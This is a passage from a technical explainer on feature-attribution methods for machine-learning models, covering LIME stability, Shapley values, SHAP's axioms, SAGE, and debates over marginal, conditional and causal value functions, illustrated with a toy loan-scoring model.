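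Both teams used a width of 0.25. Tan and colleagues chose Euclidean distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested for images, while the software's default is cosine distance. Suppose a photograph has 20 patches and a mask hides ten of them. The mask's weight is about 0.5 with the default distance and about 10⁻⁷⁰ with Euclidean distance. Under Euclidean distance, only masks that hide at most one patch have any real influence, and a random mask has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of hiding so few. The software also adds a ridge penalty, which pulls every coefficient towards zero. When almost all the weights are tiny, the penalty dominates the fit and the order of the patches is mostly noise.

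The number of inputs also affects how stable the explanation is. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, explained a classifier of scanned documents using several ways of dividing the page. The rank correlation between runs was 0.43 with LIME's default method for finding patches, which groups nearby pixels of similar colour. It was 0.93 with boxes around pieces of text, and 0.975 with a grid of 16 squares. Finer divisions generally needed more masks to produce stable explanations.

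The division also affected what the explanations revealed. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers trained on this collection often rely on printed identification codes. In a sample of 60 documents, explanations based on text boxes ranked such a code first in 15. Another standard patch method ranked the code among its top five patches in only five of those 15 documents, and the code's average rank in the other ten was about 39.

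LIME can be fairly stable on ordinary tables of data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used it to explain a random forest that predicts from 12 features whether a person earns over $50,000. With 5,000 altered cases per explanation, the median rank correlation between runs was 0.944, and the top three features typically stayed the same. A regression-based version of SHAP reached 0.997, although the two methods were not given equal amounts of computation.

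### How well the fixes work

An obvious way to make LIME's explanations more consistent is to draw more samples. One variant, S-LIME, uses statistical tests to decide how many it needs, but Tan and colleagues note that this can take much longer. *ITL-LIME* (2025) compares several variants by whether they select the same features in repeated runs. In one test on a neural network, the agreement was 0.79 for standard LIME, 0.97 for S-LIME and 1.00 for ITL-LIME, which replaces random samples with real cases similar to the original. A perfect score doesn't show that the explanations are accurate, because a method that always selected the same features, regardless of the model, would also score 1.00.

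To fix this, Tan and colleagues draw masks close to the original and weight them all equally. In theory this gives the same answer as LIME with far fewer samples, and they report stable explanations from only 200 to 400. At a width of 0.25, the overlap between runs was 0.98 with 256 masks. But at that width, their formula gives each patch only about a 1 in 9 million chance of being hidden. Nearly every altered photograph would be identical to the original, and the fit would give all patches the same coefficient, so the high overlap may be little evidence of stability. At a width of 0.5, where masks do hide patches, the overlap was 0.69 with 256 masks and 0.77 with 1,024.

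Other fixes are meant to make the altered cases more realistic, but they can make the explanations less stable. Lindl and colleagues filled hidden patches with plausible scenery from an image-generating model instead of a flat colour. This improved a score that measures how well the highlighted region alone supports the prediction, but agreement between runs fell from 0.889 to 0.852. They suggest that agreement fell partly because the scenery generated for one patch depends on which other patches are hidden.

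An explanation that never changes can still come from a linear model that fits badly. R², a common measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear model accounts for. With equal weights, R² is 0.96 for the loan score. In Patel's income data, the median was only 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations had an R² below 0.5. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 showing users an estimate of the fit alongside the coefficients.

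## Dividing a prediction with Shapley values

Occlusion counted the 20 points from the term 20ab twice because it removed each feature only from the complete case. The Shapley value also measures what a feature adds when we know only some of the others, or none, and averages the results.

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v. For any group of players S, called a coalition, v(S) is what the group could earn without the other players. To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and let v(S) be the model's output when we know only the features in S. When S contains every feature, v(S) is the prediction.

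Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so something has to fill the gaps. This section mostly uses the marginal value function, which takes the missing values from background data, a sample of past cases, and averages the outputs. For the loan applicant who scored 60:

- With nothing known, v is the average score, 25.
- With only her income known, her score could be 40 or 60, depending on savings. Each is equally likely, so v is 50.
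- With only her savings known, her score could be 0 or 60, so v is 30.
- With both known, v is 60.

Home ownership never changes v, because f does not use it.

### Averaging over every order

Suppose we reveal the applicant's features one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in v. The credit depends on the order, and three features have six possible orders.

| Order | Income | Savings | Home |
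|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, home | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Income, home, savings | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Home, income, savings | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Savings, income, home | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Savings, home, income | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Home, savings, income | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| **Average** | **27.5** | **7.5** | **0** |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 35, the gap between her score of 60 and the average of 25.

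For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the amount by which v changes when i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and n! orders in total. With three features, the first bracket is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Income therefore gets 25/3 + 30/6 + 25/6 + 30/3 = 27.5.

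The same averaging gives credit to inputs that can substitute for each other. Occlusion gave zero to both features in the model that approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor. If absent features count as "no", whichever feature we reveal first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5.

For a linear model, the order makes no difference. A feature with weight w always changes v by the same amount, so

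φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

If a score rises by 2 points per thousand dollars of income and the average income is $30,000, an applicant who earns $45,000 gets 30 points for income. One who earns $30,000 gets none, however large the weight. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* gives this formula, the weight times the difference from the average, and credits it to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, but uses the model's constant term as the starting point. The starting point and the shares add up to the prediction only if the starting point is the average prediction.

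### Four rules that fix the formula

There are many other ways to divide 35 points. The usual case for this one is that no other method obeys all four of these rules:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the difference between v with every feature known and v with none known.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same contribution to every coalition get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
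- **Additivity:** if we add two value functions together, each feature's share is the sum of its shares under the two.

Textbooks credit this result to Shapley's 1953 paper, although *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that the paper itself used a different set of axioms.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which we can follow on the loan data. We can build any value function by adding up simple games, each of which is worth a fixed amount if every member of a particular group is present and nothing otherwise. The applicant's v starts at 25 and rises by 25 when we know her income, by 5 when we know her savings, and by another 5 when we know both. In each simple game, players outside the group get nothing by the null player rule, and those inside split the amount equally by symmetry and efficiency. Additivity lets us sum these shares, so income gets 25 + 2.5 = 27.5 and savings gets 5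 + 2.5 = 7.5.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) explains that dropping the efficiency rule allows a whole family of methods that weight each coalition by its size. One of them, the Banzhaf value, weights all coalitions equally. Suppose a model multiplies three yes-or-no inputs, all equal to 1, and absent inputs count as 0. An input changes the output only when the other two are present, which is one coalition in four, so each input gets a Banzhaf value of 1/4. These values add up to 3/4, while the Shapley values, 1/3 each, add up to the model's output of 1.

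*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes an alternative to efficiency, under which merging two players should not change their combined share. If we merge two of the three inputs, the pair's Banzhaf value stays at 1/2, but its Shapley value falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The boundaries between patches of a photograph are arbitrary, so some users might prefer this rule to efficiency when the input is a photograph.

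### SHAP and its uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee approached the problem by treating an explanation as a small model in its own right:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME's linear models have this form. So do the results of DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through a neural network, and of three earlier methods based on Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee asked for three properties:

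- **Local accuracy:** the starting value φ₀ and the attributions add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature absent from the original case, such as a word that a message does not contain, gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, its attribution does not fall.

Their theorem states that only Shapley values have all three properties. They concluded that any other method of this form must violate local accuracy or consistency. For example, LIME with equal weights violates local accuracy on the loan model because LIME's linear model gave the applicant 55 instead of 60.

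Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that the theorem relies heavily on earlier work. In 1985 H. Peyton Young proved that efficiency, symmetry and a rule much like consistency lead to the Shapley value, without assuming additivity. Lundberg and Lee also drew on Štrumbelj and Kononenko's work and on Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick's Quantitative Input Influence (2016), which measures how much an input or group of inputs affects an output under a stated intervention. Datta, Sen and Zick had independently arrived at almost the same sampling method as Štrumbelj and Kononenko.

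The theorem is false as printed. Lundberg and Lee left out symmetry because they believed consistency implied it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample that also works on the loan data. If we always reveal income first, then savings, then home ownership, the applicant's attributions are 25, 10 and 0. They add up correctly, and a feature never loses credit when all its contributions rise, but they are not Shapley values. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, proves that the theorem holds once symmetry is added.

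The correction doesn't change any SHAP value, but it means users have to want equal treatment of features for its own sake, and some don't. Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat proposed averaging only over orders that fit what is known about cause and effect, such as those that place causes before their effects.

### What uniqueness leaves open

The theorem gives a unique answer only after someone has chosen v. If we replaced the applicant's missing features with zeros instead of values from past cases, income would get 50 and savings 10. Those numbers satisfy all four rules, as do 27.5 and 7.5. Sundararajan and Najmi list many published versions of v and argue that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That seems too strong, since the theorem reduces the choice of method to the choice of v, but it doesn't help with that choice.

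The rules also apply to v, not to f. Suppose we fill in the missing features only with values that are plausible given the known ones. Learning that the applicant owns a home then raises v from 25 to 50, because every homeowner in the data has a high income. Home ownership is no longer a null player, even though f doesn't use it. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes that used only three of ten measurements. With a value function of this kind, the other seven measurements also received non-zero attributions.

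Even the marginal value function can give credit to a feature that makes no difference to a person's score. For example, an applicant with savings but a low income scores 0 with or without the savings. If we reveal savings first, v rises from 25 to 30. If we reveal income first, v drops to 0 and savings then add nothing. Savings therefore get the average of 5 and 0, which is 2.5 points.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that scores like this mislead people into examining unimportant features, and that the approach is "fundamentally flawed". It defines relevance logically, so that a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. A low income guarantees a score of 0, so savings are irrelevant. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the possible reply that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. It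 responds that Štrumbelj and Kononenko justified the method by saying that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero.

The reply is correct about the mathematics. The 2.5 points are an average over states of knowledge, including some in which the applicant's income is still unknown. But an applicant would be wrong to conclude from them that savings had raised the score, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko's justification holds only if "influence" means influence on v.

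Sundararajan and Najmi address this by fixing a single baseline input and stating the rules about f itself. They need two more rules to single out the Shapley value. A feature's units must not affect its attribution, and if the output never falls as a feature rises, that feature's attribution must not fall either. Replacing the second rule with one of proportionality leads to Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the case. For example, if f = (x₁ + x₂)³, the inputs are 5 and 1, and the baseline is zero, the output is 216. Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. The choice between the two methods depends on which rule the user prefers.

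### Do the rules suit explanations?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that rules designed for sharing money lack a justification when used to explain a model. They object mainly to additivity, which a standard game theory textbook calls "mathematically convenient". Adding two games has no obvious meaning for someone explaining a single model.

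Without additivity, we could give null players zero and divide the rest equally. Income and savings would get 17.5 points each, although income affects the score far more. Kumar and colleagues accept that an equal split would be useless for a linear model, but argue that Shapley values can be just as uninformative for other models. Their example is a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. The value function stays at zero until every input is known, so all the inputs get equal shares, whatever their values.

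With inputs of 10 and 0.1, for instance, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5. Equal shares make sense in one way, because doubling either input doubles the output. But they don't reflect the different effects of adding 1 to each input, which raises the output to 11 for the smaller input and only to 1.1 for the larger.

Several arguments support additivity. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that because an attribution summarises a model linearly, it should preserve any linear structure the model already has. A random forest averages its trees, so a feature's attribution for the forest should be the average of its attributions for the trees. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that, for scores based on a model's loss, additivity means in practice that the scores from two data sets add up to the score for the pooled data.

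Young's theorem is a better defence because it does not assume additivity. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) applies a version of it to features. The theorem assumes only efficiency, symmetry and the rule that a feature making the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same share in both. The equal split breaks this rule, since income's share would fall if savings contributed less, even with income's marginal contributions unchanged. Additivity follows from Young's rules. But these rules still refer to every coalition, and Verdinelli and Wasserman question in *Feature Importance* (2023) why the importance of a feature in one model should depend on all the smaller sets of features.

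Kumar and colleagues challenge efficiency less directly. Because the shares must add up to a fixed total, they depend on which features count as players. When plausible values replace the missing features, the applicant's savings get 8.3 points if home ownership is a player and 7.5 if it is not, although the model ignores home ownership. Sundararajan and Najmi treat efficiency as part of the question, since the task is to divide up the whole gap. That is reasonable for someone who asks why the score was 60 instead of 25, but less so for someone who asks what would change the score. The right answers to that second question are occlusion's 60 and 20, which need not add up to the gap.

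Kumar and colleagues also use a beetle example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations, and this one has both. People prefer to explain the wings by temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues think this conflicts with an additive split. But if we count absent causes as "off", the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so temperature still gets much more credit than either mutation.

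Lundberg and Lee found a little evidence that people divide credit as Shapley values do. They described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for one with both, and 0 for one with neither. They asked 30 people to divide the score of 2 between the symptoms. Shapley values give each symptom 1 point, while occlusion would give each −3. In this task and a similar one about sharing prize money, people's most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. But the instructions asked people to divide a total, so the study could not show whether they would choose to explain a score by dividing it.

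Verdinelli and Wasserman raise a more practical problem, asking what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point to one answer in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. Shapley values are the coefficients of the additive formula that best fits v across all coalitions, under a particular set of weights. For the loan applicant, the formula starts at 25 and adds 27.5 for income and 7.5 for savings. It gives 52.5 when we know only her income (v is 50) and 32.5 when we know only her savings (v is 30), and it matches v exactly when we know both or neither. This gives the number a definite meaning, although Covert and colleagues admit that the weights are "perhaps not intuitive".

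### From single predictions to a whole data set

SHAP users often want to rank features across a whole data set. A common method is to average each feature's absolute Shapley values over all cases. Absolute values are needed because, in the loan model, positive and negative values cancel out exactly with the marginal value function and the whole data set as background.

| High income | Savings | Score | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of savings |
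|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 22.5 | −7.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −27.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −22.5 | −2.5 |
| | | **Average size** | **25** | **5** |

The mean absolute SHAP value shows how far a feature moves the predictions, but not whether it makes them more accurate. If a model had learned random noise from some column, that column could still rank highly. Covert and colleagues therefore call this use of SHAP heuristic and propose a different measure, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). Its value function is the reduction in the model's loss:

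v(S) = loss when predicting the average for everyone − loss when the model knows only S

Suppose the outcome is again exactly 40a + 20ab. Predicting 25 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 675. Knowing income reduces this error by 625, knowing savings reduces it by 25, and knowing both reduces it to zero. With the marginal value function, the SAGE values are 637.5 for income, 37.5 for savings and 0 for home ownership, which add up to 675. The value for income is 17 times the value for savings, compared with five times under the mean absolute SHAP value, mainly because squared error gives extra weight to large differences. By additivity, a SAGE value is the average of the Shapley values that explain the loss on each case.

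The idea of dividing up a model's accuracy is older than SHAP. In 2001 Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin used Shapley values to divide the R² of a linear regression among its inputs.

To test SAGE, Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of features from each of five data sets. They then measured the correlation between the total score of the features in a subset and the retrained model's performance. SAGE was the best or nearly the best method on all five, but its correlation was never more than about 0.003 above that of permutation importance, which is much simpler. Both did far better than removing one feature at a time and retraining, which had a correlation of −0.45 on images of handwritten digits, where losing a single pixel hardly affects performance.

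SAGE also helped find corrupted data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in test data about bank customers, the model became less accurate and the SAGE value for month fell sharply, which pointed to the corrupted column.

*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) uses simple counterexamples to show that the axioms can work against selecting features by keeping those with the highest global scores. The lender's data provide another counterexample. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with plausible values replacing the missing features, although in practice they use the marginal version. Under their definition, income and home ownership get 316.7 each and savings get 41.7. A lender who kept the top two would have two copies of the same information and a mean squared error of 50, while income and savings together would predict perfectly. Symmetry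 gives the two copies equal scores, and no axiom accounts for the second adding nothing to the first.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes the related objection that Shapley values can give importance to irrelevant features, which undermines their use in scientific discovery. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE can credit features the model does not use, but consider this desirable in some cases.

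Sarpong and Commey reply to Fryer and colleagues that selecting features is a separate task, which needs a game designed for it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) finds that methods that choose a set of features, instead of scoring each one, satisfy versions of symmetry and the null player rule but apparently not of efficiency or additivity. These two rules are too weak to single out one method, so a lender choosing which columns to keep would do better to compare the accuracy of models trained on different sets.

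## What replaces an input that has been removed

Most models need a value for every input, so anyone who computes a Shapley value must decide what to substitute for the inputs that are removed. Many other explanation methods raise the same problem. *Explaining by Removing* covers 26 methods and finds that they differ in three choices: how they remove features, which output they examine, and how they summarise the results. Occlusion and permutation importance, for example, both remove one feature at a time, but they insert different values and examine different outputs.

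The paper also argues that once we remove a feature, its original value should no longer affect the result. Some techniques don't meet this requirement. Blurring part of a photograph leaves large shapes such as mountains visible. LIME's software for tables always picks a replacement that differs from the original value, so the replacement for a yes-or-no feature reveals the original.

Training a separate model on each subset of the features avoids the need for replacements. With ten features, this takes 1,024 models. The attributions then describe that collection of models, not the one model that made the prediction.

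### Four rules for filling the gaps

In the table below, x is the case we want to explain, S is the set of known features and R is the rest. E means an average. The do(…) notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and means that someone sets a value rather than observes it. The last column gives v for the loan applicant when we know only that she owns a home.

| Rule | v(S) | Source of the missing values | v, knowing only home ownership |
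|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(x_S, r_R) | One reference case r, here all zeros | 0 |
| Marginal | E[f(x_S, X_R)] | Past cases chosen at random | 25 |
| Conditional | E[f(x_S, X_R), given X_S = x_S] | Past cases that share the known values | 50 |
| Causal | E[f(x_S, X_R), given do(X_S = x_S)] | The values that would follow if someone set S | 25 or 50 |

With the zero baseline, the formula scores a homeowner who has neither a high income nor savings, and returns 0. The marginal rule combines her home with the incomes and savings of all past applicants, which gives the overall average of 25. The conditional rule uses only past homeowners, who all have a high income and an average score of 50. The causal rule requires us to know what would happen if someone gave an applicant a home. Under this rule, v is 50 if the home would lead to a high income and 25 if it would leave income unchanged.

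Names for these rules vary across papers, so the formula is a safer guide to which rule a paper uses. Many researchers call the conditional rule "observational" and the marginal rule "interventional". *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) instead uses "interventional" for the causal rule and "random" for the marginal one.

When all features are independent, the marginal and conditional rules agree, because knowing one feature's value doesn't help predict the others. Sundararajan and Najmi add that if the model is also linear, a baseline of average feature values gives the same attributions. The dispute therefore concerns data with dependent features, which includes most real data.

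### Two lenders with identical scores

Under the conditional rule, learning either the applicant's income or her home ownership raises v from 25 to 50, and learning the other then adds nothing. Savings add 5 points if we reveal them first, which happens in two of the six orders, and 10 points otherwise, for an average of 8.3 points. Income and home ownership split the remaining 26.7 points equally.

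The second lender's model, g = 40c + 20bc, uses home ownership instead of income and gives every real applicant the same score as f does. This table compares the two models.

| Rule | f: income / savings / home | g: income / savings / home |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 50 / 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 / 50 |
| Marginal | 27.5 / 7.5 / 0 | 0 / 7.5 / 27.5 |
| Conditional | 13.3 / 8.3 / 13.3 | 13.3 / 8.3 / 13.3 |

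The marginal attributions for income and home ownership swap, but the conditional ones stay the same. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) that conditional attributions are the same for any two models that agree on all realistic cases, because the conditional rule runs them only on such cases.

The marginal attributions show how differently the two lenders would treat someone with a high income but no home, and the conditional ones don't show this. But no such applicant exists, so the difference has never affected anyone's score.

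Datta, Sen and Zick draw each missing feature separately, which breaks the links among the missing features as well as their links with the known ones. This can change the total that the attributions must add up to, as Sundararajan and Najmi show with a product of two features. In the lender's data, a model that outputs 1 only for applicants with both a high income and a home has an average output of 0.5. Drawing income and home ownership separately lowers that average to 0.25, so an approved applicant's attributions would add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

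### Choosing a baseline

A fixed baseline is the easiest rule to compute, and it makes the comparison explicit. With the zero baseline, the attributions divide the whole score of 60, because the reference applicant scores 0. We could instead compare our applicant with someone who has the same income and a home but no savings. The scores then differ by 20 points, all of which are attributed to savings.

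Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. They suggest explaining a rejection with a baseline that matches the applicant on everything she cannot change, such as her age. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only what she could change, such as whether she has a diploma.

The drawback is that a feature always gets an attribution of zero if its value equals the baseline. An applicant with a high income and no savings gets zero for savings under the zero baseline, but −7.5 under the marginal rule, because having no savings puts her below other applicants. When no baseline is clearly right, which is often the case, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging the attributions over many baselines drawn from the data, which is the marginal rule.

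Averaging can assign different amounts of credit to features that the model treats alike, which some consider a fault. Suppose a model gives one point for each of two independent yes-or-no features, one of which 90% of people have and the other only 10%. Someone with both gets 0.1 for the common feature and 0.9 for the rare one. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, find this result sensible because the rare feature does more to set this person's score apart from the average. That seems right if the question is why the score is unusual.

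### The case for changing the model's inputs

Janzing and colleagues' main argument is for the marginal rule over the conditional one. They distinguish an applicant's real features from the numbers that enter the model. In the world, income and home ownership may affect each other in ways that nobody knows. Inside the computer, the only causal relation that matters is that the inputs determine the output. If a clerk changes the home ownership field on the lender's form, the income field stays as it was. The effect of setting some inputs while the others vary as usual is therefore

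E[output, given do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

which is the marginal rule. The conditional rule measures what we would learn from noticing that an applicant owns a home, and this includes the effect of the high income that comes with it.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule, and used the marginal rule in practice as an approximation that assumes independent features. Contrary to this usual account, Janzing and colleagues think SHAP values should be defined with the marginal rule, and that the conditional definition is wrong. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

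Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, takes the criticism further. For a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where both features have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the conditional attribution of the first feature is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model is 10x₂ and the correlation is 0.9, someone with x₁ = 1 gets 4.5 points for x₁, which the model ignores. Rozenfeld shows that this formula averages the results under two causal assumptions. Under one, the first feature causes the second, so we always reveal the first before the second. Under the other, we reverse the order.

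The loan data show the same pattern. If we reveal income before home ownership, income gets 26.7 points and home ownership gets 0. If we reveal home ownership first, the numbers swap. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 13.3 points, which is exactly its conditional attribution. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation, in both directions at once, and is "fundamentally flawed".

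This conclusion follows only if we read the attributions as causal effects. If we instead read v as a forecast of the score from partial information, we make no causal claim, and home ownership does help forecast the score.

Even when read as a forecast, though, a conditional attribution can mislead readers about the direction of an effect. Consider a loan example adapted from Sundararajan and Najmi. A model awards 100 points for a high income and 1 point for savings. A third of applicants have both, a third have only a high income, and a third have only savings. An applicant with a high income and no savings gets an attribution of about +16 for her lack of savings, because everyone without savings in this data has a high income. An applicant with both gets about −8 for having savings. A reader would conclude that the lender penalises savers, even though savings add a point to the score.

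### The case for realistic inputs

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, want v(S) to be as close as possible to the model's prediction when only the features in S are known. They use the conditional average of the prediction given those features, which minimizes expected squared error. They warn that the independence assumption in SHAP's standard approximation can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

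*Explaining by Removing* proves that, for a given distribution of the data, only the conditional rule gives values consistent with the laws of probability for every set of features. The marginal rule fails for the model that approves only applicants with both a high income and a home, who make up half the data. Under this rule, v is 0.5 for someone with a high income and 0 for someone without one. Half the applicants fall into each group, so these values average 0.25 and cannot all be correct forecasts, because the model approves half of all applicants. Under the conditional rule, the values are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The marginal rule does give consistent values when the features are independent. A fixed baseline gives them only for an imaginary population in which everyone is the reference case.

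A defender of the marginal rule can reply that v is the average result of an experiment on the model, not a forecast. In practice, though, the experiment can run the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels as "dog". If black pixels replace the missing parts of a real photograph of a dog, the explanation partly describes this quirk.

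The effect on a loan applicant's attributions can be large. Suppose training had added a term to f, much like the one that distorted the shuffling scores, that gives 100 extra points to anyone who owns a home without a high income. No real applicant fits that description, so no real score changes, but our applicant's marginal attributions go from 27.5, 7.5 and 0 to 2.5, 7.5 and 25. Home ownership now seems to be the main reason for her score. The conditional attributions do not change.

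Rozenfeld calls such faults practical problems, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate poorly, and expects that analysts can often fix them at least partly. More data would help where some combinations of inputs are merely rare, but not for this lender, because its high-income applicants always own a home.

Frye and colleagues tested how often the marginal rule gives a wrong answer, using simulated data for which they knew the right one. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of cases, the features were all near 0 or all near 1. The rest were outliers, with the first five features near 0 and the other 15 near 1, or the reverse. A forest-based detector found every outlier. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the first five features.

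About a quarter of the explanations under the marginal rule failed this test when the features had very little noise, and about two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional rule failed far less often. The marginal rule failed because it combined features from cases near 0 with features from cases near 1, which created new outliers. The test suits the conditional rule, since an outlier is by definition an unusual combination. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact formula that generated the data, so they did not have to estimate the conditional averages.

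That estimation is difficult with real data. The simplest approach is to average the predictions for past cases that match the known values, but with precise measurements there may be no matches. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in a case is unique, every feature gets the same attribution. Any single feature identifies the case, so the first one revealed gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders splits that credit equally. In their data on 442 diabetes patients, adding a tiny amount of noise would make the attributions for sex and body mass index identical. Accepting near matches helps, but two reasonable definitions of "near" gave different attributions. This objection applies only to one way of estimating the conditional rule, but every alternative also needs assumptions about how the features depend on each other.

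### Matching the rule to the question

Chen and colleagues, who compared the two rules in mortality, loan and gene experiments, argue that neither is right in general. They recommend the marginal rule for attributions that are true to the model and the conditional rule for attributions that are true to the data. In their view, the first aim fits most uses of explanation methods, since people usually want to explain the model itself. They also reject the view that having two rules is a fatal flaw in using Shapley values.

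An experiment by Frye and colleagues supports part of this division. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these drugs and used Shapley values to divide the gains in accuracy among the ten. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over the data. The conditional rule therefore measured how well each drug predicts LSD use, not only how the original forest works.

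However, this agreement depends on a good model. Frye and colleagues prove that conditional attributions describe the relation between features and outcomes when the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones. If the model is poor, the conditional rule averages its wrong predictions, and the attributions may not be true to the data. The phrase "true to the model" also needs qualifying, because the model includes its behaviour on inputs that never occur, as with the extra 100 points.

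The choice of replacement is hardest in audits for discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two models made the same prediction for 98.5% of people in the data. The marginal attribution for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional attributions were similar for both models.

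Frye and colleagues conclude that the marginal rule can hide bias. The score of zero was correct in that the new model no longer responded to the sex field, but an auditor would be wrong to infer that predictions for men and women had changed. Conversely, the conditional score can be large because sex correlates with a legitimate input such as working hours, so it cannot show on its own that a model discriminates. Chen and colleagues note that a simple analysis of correlations can also reveal which inputs stand in for an excluded feature.

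### Adding knowledge of causes

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) agree with Janzing and colleagues that attributions should describe interventions, but disagree about what the intervention changes. Janzing and colleagues treat a change in income as someone typing a new number into the form, with every other input left the same. Heskes and colleagues treat it as the applicant getting a raise, which may also change other inputs, such as whether the applicant owns a home.

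Bicycle rentals in Washington show how the marginal and causal rules differ. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C, and a model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal rule gives almost the same explanation for both predictions, attributing them mainly to temperature. The causal rule attributes the effect of a season's usual weather to the season itself, so its explanations for the two days differ, because 13°C is cool for October and mild for December.

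Analysts rarely have the complete map of how features cause each other that the causal rule ideally requires. Heskes and colleagues instead have the analyst sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order, such as season before weather. For correlated features within a group, the analyst must say whether they influence each other or share a hidden cause. The analyst then estimates how the features depend on each other, as for the conditional rule.

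The lender's data are consistent with three causal stories about income and home ownership. For each story, this table gives the attributions for f under the causal rule and under the asymmetric method of Frye, Feige and Rowat, which uses the conditional rule but averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects.

| Assumption | Causal rule: income / savings / home | Asymmetric method: income / savings / home |
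|---|---|---|
| Income leads to a home | 27.5 / 7.5 / 0 | 26.7 / 8.3 / 0 |
| A home leads to income | 13.3 / 8.3 / 13.3 | 0 / 8.3 / 26.7 |
| A steady job leads to both | 27.5 / 7.5 / 0 | 13.3 / 8.3 / 13.3 |

If owning a home leads to income, the asymmetric method gives home ownership all the credit the two features share and gives nothing to income, the only one of the two that f uses. This makes sense for someone looking for the root cause, but not for checking the formula. If a steady job leads to both, neither feature comes before the other, so the method gives the conditional attributions, which credit home ownership with an effect it doesn't have. Heskes and colleagues consider this a mistake, and the causal rule avoids it.

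The asymmetric method also uses the conditional rule, so it gives g the same attributions as f. The causal rule can give them different attributions. If income leads to a home, for instance, it gives income 27.5 points under f but 13.3 under g, where income matters only because it leads to a home.

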